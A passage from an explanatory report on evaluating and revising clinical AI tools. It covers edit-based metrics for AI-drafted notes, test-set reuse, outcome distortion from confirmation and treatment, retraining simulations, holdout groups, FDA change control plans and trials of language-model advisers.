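The method has several advantages. The person who edits the note was in the room with the patient and is responsible for what it says. The edits come from ordinary visits rather than from a selected test set, and collecting them costs almost nothing. A company that sees doctors correcting the same drug name hundreds of times can fix the problem within days. Kang and Zhang also cite a randomised study in cancer clinics that found productivity gains with the company's software.

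When a draft note is scored by the share of its words the doctor leaves unchanged, a high score may only mean that the doctor didn't read it. Suppose a 400-word draft contains a wrong dose that takes up three words. The draft scores 99.25% if a careful doctor corrects the dose, but 100% if a hurried doctor signs the note without reading it and leaves in an error that could harm the patient.

Using edits for training can make this worse. Knowtex's software learns from each doctor's signed notes and uses the last visit's note to draft the next one. A wrong dose that the doctor misses could therefore reappear at the next visit and, if missed again, count as accepted text again. Edits also need interpretation, because a doctor may delete a sentence because it is false or because it is true but badly written.

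Kang and Zhang acknowledge most of these problems. They say that acceptance is not the same as correctness, and that some of the retained text was carried forward from earlier notes. They propose measuring how long doctors spend reviewing each draft, since a high score with almost no reading time would suggest that nobody had checked the draft. However, they don't report those times, and they withhold the share of drafts that doctors signed and the share of the final notes that the software wrote. Without these figures, the 97.99% could largely reflect standard phrases that doctors never intended to change.

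Edits are more useful for finding failures for clinicians to sort than for measuring quality directly. To find the errors that doctors missed, someone else has to compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. Knowtex says it audits signed notes for factual errors, but it has not published the results.

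## Testing a revised model again

A revised model usually gets a higher score than the old one, because developers keep revising it until it does. The higher score may come from real progress, from luck, or from records that the old model's use has distorted.

### Reusing a test set

Suppose developers produce 20 versions of a model, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, and test them on the same 200 patients with the disease. Chance would typically move each version's measured sensitivity by about 2.5 percentage points (the standard error). If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score nearly 90% on average. The developers would pick that version and report a gain of almost five points, but it would still find only 85% of cases in new patients.

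Versions of the same model mostly miss the same patients, which makes the effect smaller. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the top score would be about 87%, a two-point gain that could still be mistaken for a real improvement.

Developers can make this mistake without producing 20 finished versions. Each time they look at the missed cases, adjust the model and score it again, they fit it a little more closely to those 200 patients. The kidney model's developers recognised this when they stopped treating their first 150 silent-test patients as an independent test.

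The simplest safeguard is to test the revised model on fresh data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that test data be independent of the data used to train and tune the model, and generally come from several other sites. Fresh data can be hard to collect. In the southern Indian retinopathy programme, a team would need about 5,400 new patients to find 200 severe cases.

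A sealed test set allows more versions of a model to be tested on the same patients' data. An outside group keeps the images and answers, the developers send in a model, and the group tells them only whether it passed. A detailed list of errors would help the developers more, but it would also let them fit the next version to the test.

Even a sealed test set needs a limit on how many times it can be used. If a useless revision has a 5% chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The group could allow three attempts and require stronger evidence at each to keep the total risk near 5%. It could also replace the oldest records every year and release them for training, which would keep the test up to date as cameras and patients change.

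The old test set is still useful for finding errors that the revision introduced. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends repeating every test from before the original launch whenever developers refine a model. Suppose the old version finds 170 of 200 cases and the new one finds 180. The new version may have gained 16 cases and lost six. Clinicians should review those six, because staff may have learned to rely on the tool for similar patients.

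### Confirming only the flagged patients

Testing a revised model on new patients is not enough if its results determine whose diagnosis is checked. In a hypothetical example, a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. The clinic gives a confirming test to everyone the model flags and to nobody else. Four of the patients the model missed return later with symptoms.

| | Patients | Actually ill | Recorded as ill |
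|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 80 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 830 | 20 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | | 80% | 95% |

The clinic's records make the model look much better than it is, and they also make it hard for a better model to score higher. If a new version flagged ten of the 16 people whose illness nobody discovered, all ten would count as false alarms under these records. Retraining on the same records would train the model to classify people like those 16 as healthy.

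The clinic can correct this by giving the confirming test to a random sample of the people the model cleared. A sample of one in ten would be 83 people, with two ill patients on average, but about one such sample in eight would contain none. The clinic would learn more by sampling heavily from people whose scores were just below the threshold, then giving each of them less weight in the calculation. If the confirming test is cheap, the clinic can check everyone, as one Thai hospital did for retinopathy.

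### Treated patients who look like false alarms

Treatment can distort the records in the other direction. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients who are about to deteriorate. Of its next 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40.

| | If nobody intervened | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
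| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 810 | 810 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The 40 patients whom the alert saved look the same in the records as patients who were never in danger. A manager might raise the threshold because of these apparent false alarms, and some patients who need treatment would then go untreated. A model retrained on these records would underestimate how dangerous the warning signs are.

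### Simulations of repeated retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated what happens when developers keep retraining on such records, using data from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided a Boston hospital's intensive-care records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They assumed that in the next period staff would act on some of the model's correct warnings and save those patients, so they changed the patients' outcomes from death to survival. They then retrained the model and repeated the process.

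Even when warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, the model got worse. After one round of retraining, AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the warnings changed no outcomes. At a threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity was 27% instead of 44%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell less, from 60% to 48%. In its coverage of these results, HealthDay (2023) reported that specificity fell by 9 to 39% of its original value after retraining.

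That is a surprisingly large effect for so few changed outcomes. Some of it may come from another assumption, that 1% of the patients the model correctly cleared would die because staff neglected them. Those deaths would be almost impossible to predict from the patient's record. The altered outcomes also stayed in the data, so the scores may reflect a worse test as well as a worse model.

One model can also spoil the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose warnings of kidney injury prevented some deaths, then trained a new model on the resulting records to predict death. Specificity fell from 63% with untouched records to 58% if the warnings had prevented 5% of the kidney injuries they correctly predicted, and to 54% if they had prevented half.

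An earlier paper, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), simulated self-fulfilling predictions of death using data from 31,269 intensive-care stays. In the simulation, the model's false alarms came true and entered its training data as deaths. If doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate rose with each update, though AUROC stayed steady for one type of model.

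Adam and colleagues also found that, with clean records, a model they updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest data and never changed. When predictions could affect outcomes, the unchanged model did better. They deliberately made this second test a worst case, and the false-positive rate rose much more slowly when doctors were sceptical.

A model can also get worse if nobody updates it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records and found a gradual decline in performance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers replayed six years of emergency-department data, which the model's predictions could not have affected. The original model had an average AUROC of 0.875. Retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. Retraining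 it every three months gave 0.892, so the extra retraining would have added work and risk with no benefit.

### Recording treatment and holding out a random group

Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies. They either gave the new model data on which patients staff had treated because of a prediction, or removed those patients from the training data. Both helped, but neither fully restored specificity. Adam and colleagues had more success in their setting. They removed every patient the old model had flagged and came close to the best possible result, but this method also removes most of the new examples of the disease.

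Hospitals can use these remedies only if they know who received an alert and how staff responded. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. A useful log would record the model's version, the time of the alert, whether anyone saw it and what treatment followed. But a log can't show what would have happened without treatment. If staff treat every flagged patient, the hospital has no similar untreated patients to compare them with.

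Hiding the alerts for a random group of patients solves that problem. If the hospital in the example sees 20,000 patients a year and hides alerts for 5% of them, it gets records unaffected by the alerts for 1,000 patients, including about 100 who deteriorate. Developers can use these records for retraining or testing, but not the same patient's records for both. The hospital also gets a small randomised trial of whether the alerts help.

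But the alerts in this example keep 40 of every 1,000 patients from deteriorating, so hiding them would let 40 people a year suffer avoidable harm. That would be unacceptable once the hospital knew that the alerts worked. Holding out a group therefore makes most sense soon after a hospital introduces a tool, when nobody knows whether it helps. As evidence of benefit grows, the hospital should shrink the group and then stop holding patients out.

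Adam and colleagues doubted that clinics would accept randomised decisions, because clinicians would lose trust in the model if two similar patients got different predictions. Hospitals can avoid this by randomising days or clinicians instead, as the English X-ray trial and the Kenyan trial did.

Most of the evidence for these remedies still comes from simulations. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, and that universities should recognise retraining as scholarship.

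### Change control plans

Regulators used to treat a significant change to a device as a reason for a new application. In the United States, a company can now get approval for certain changes in advance through a **predetermined change control plan**. The FDA's detailed guidance dates from December 2024, and the current version (2025) still asks for the same three parts. A plan for a retinopathy tool might look like this:

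| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What may change | The company will retrain the model to read photographs from two more cameras. |
| How the company will test it | It will score the new version once, on patients from clinics that supplied no training images. Sensitivity must be at least 90% with each new camera, and no more than one point below the original version's with the old cameras. |
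| What effect it expects | More clinics will be able to use the tool. The new cameras may produce more blurred photographs, so the software will reject these. |

The company writes the plan before it knows the results, so it can't lower the pass mark later. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, but it will probably need one if the version fails or if it departs significantly from the plan. The FDA wants each plan to cover only a limited number of specific changes and to state whether people or software will implement them. It also recommends that the product's labelling describe each change, the data behind it and the tool's current performance.

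In August 2026, GE HealthCare received clearance for MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0 with a plan of this kind. The software outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports that GE HealthCare can deploy future updates automatically. Such a plan can allow automatic updates, but it doesn't mean that the software retrains itself in the hospital. Yesil Science also points out that hospitals will have to rely on GE HealthCare's own testing.

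That reliance makes the pass mark important. Suppose a plan lets sensitivity fall by up to two percentage points with each update. After five updates, it could drop from 90% to 80% even though every version passed. A company can prevent this by always comparing the new version with the original. The FDA has a similar safeguard for competitors, who must compare their product with the version the agency cleared, as it was before any changes under the plan.

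A plan that tests only accuracy could also pass a new version that raises its alerts an hour later.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor devices continuously after sale, as Shanmugam and colleagues note. Manufacturers generally need their certifying body's approval for substantial changes to a certified device. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the American plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Other countries may follow, since the IMDRF has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

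### Which revision needs which study

Quick tests are worth repeating after every change to a model, but an expensive study is worth repeating only if the change could have affected what that study measured. *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every test after every change. That is reasonable for tests on stored data, which may take an afternoon, but it would be impractical for a randomised trial with 100,000 patients.

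| Revision | What might go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Staff get more alerts and start to ignore them | Recalculate accuracy and net benefit from stored scores, then count alerts and responses for several weeks |
| New training data | The model makes new mistakes on patients it used to handle well | Compare both versions on the same fresh patients, then run a silent test |
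| New population | Prevalence, severity, equipment or the benefit of treatment differs | External validation and a silent test in that population, plus a trial if it is unclear whether treatment helps these patients |
| New role in care | People make different decisions because of the output | An experiment with users, then a randomised trial |

Changing a model's threshold does not change its scores, so researchers do not need to retest how it ranks patients. The change can still affect care a great deal, because if a lower threshold raises the number of alerts on a ward from five a day to 20, nurses may not be able to answer them all. Researchers can use stored records to predict the number of alerts, but they cannot tell from those records how nurses will respond.

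New training data can also change how people work with the tool. Suppose a model used to miss faint tumours, and radiologists learned to look for those themselves. If the new version finds faint tumours but misses some at the edge of the image, the radiologists may keep looking for faint ones and not check the edge. An experiment with a few dozen clinicians would be worthwhile if the new version makes different errors, even if it makes fewer.

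Whether a model needs a new trial before it is used on a new population depends on whether treatment is already known to help those patients. If a retinopathy tool moves from one diabetes clinic to another, doctors already know that treating severe disease preserves sight, so checking that the tool is accurate at the new clinic may be enough. If a hospital starts using its lung cancer model on healthy smokers, high accuracy doesn't show whether finding their tumours helps them.

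Giving a model a new role calls for the most evidence, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for two radiologists could later be used to decide which mammograms no radiologist reads. It would make the same errors, but nobody would catch them. The second use would be much riskier than the first on the FDA's proposed grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid approach in principle.

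### Language models that change faster than trials

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. The last patients enrolled in July 2025, and the journal received the paper that December and accepted it in June 2026. A clinic can't tell from the result how well a current model would advise its staff. Agweyu and colleagues accept this. They call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better and be safer.

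Such trials are still useful because they test the model together with the people and steps around it, which change much more slowly than the model does. The Kenyan officers often ignored sound advice, and a better model can't help much if that continues. The Kenyan trial also showed how rarely treatment fails in these clinics, which the planners of any later trial will need to know whatever model they test.

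This reply has limits, because a new model can change how staff behave. If it raised fewer trivial alerts, officers might take the rest more seriously. It might also detect problems that GPT-4o missed, which physicians could not have found by reviewing GPT-4o's red alerts. A newer model could therefore help patients more than the trial estimated, but it could also harm them.

Before switching models, a clinic network could run the old and new ones on the same 2,000 recent visits. Physicians would compare the advice without knowing which model wrote it, and the network would count the alerts from each. If the new advice were at least as good and the alerts were similar in number and kind, the trial of the old model would still be a fair guide to how staff would respond to the new one. If the new model raised half as many alerts, or gave advice on topics the old one didn't cover, the network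 would need a new study with its clinicians.

Researchers and hospitals also need to know exactly which version of a model a trial tested. The Kenyan paper identifies its model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the trial began enrolling patients on 22 April. Either the model changed during the first weeks of the trial or the paper gives the wrong release.

Change control plans fit language models poorly. A company can say in advance what it expects from adding images from two cameras, but it can't say much about a model that another firm has not yet built. It could still commit in advance to a test, such as a sealed set of cases with a maximum rate of harmful advice. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and British officials have discussed rules better suited to these products.

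Investigators can also let developers update a model during a trial. Shanmugam and colleagues describe adaptive trials in which developers retrain the model partway through, for example to remove a bias or add a new type of scan, with safeguards against overfitting and unnoticed declines in performance. They warn that these trials need closer ethical oversight because an update could put patients at risk.

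These trials, like a reused test set, can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. This will happen if developers see the trial's results, retrain on its patients and then count those patients in the final analysis. The investigators should therefore set the dates of updates in advance, withhold outcomes from the developers until each period ends, and test every new version silently before it is used in care. They should also keep randomising patients to care without the tool throughout the trial, because otherwise the effect of a mild flu season after an update could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

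With these safeguards, the trial can show whether a regularly updated tool, which is what hospitals buy, helps patients. It is much less able to show which version helped. If a trial of 9,000 patients has one update halfway through, each version is tested on about 4,500 patients, half of them in the control group. That is too few to compare the versions on a rare outcome.

After the trial, a cheaper way to test each update is to release it to clinics in random order, a month apart, and compare alerts, prescriptions and referrals between clinics that have it and those still waiting. A month would be too short to detect a small change in deaths, but long enough to notice if clinicians had stopped reading the advice.
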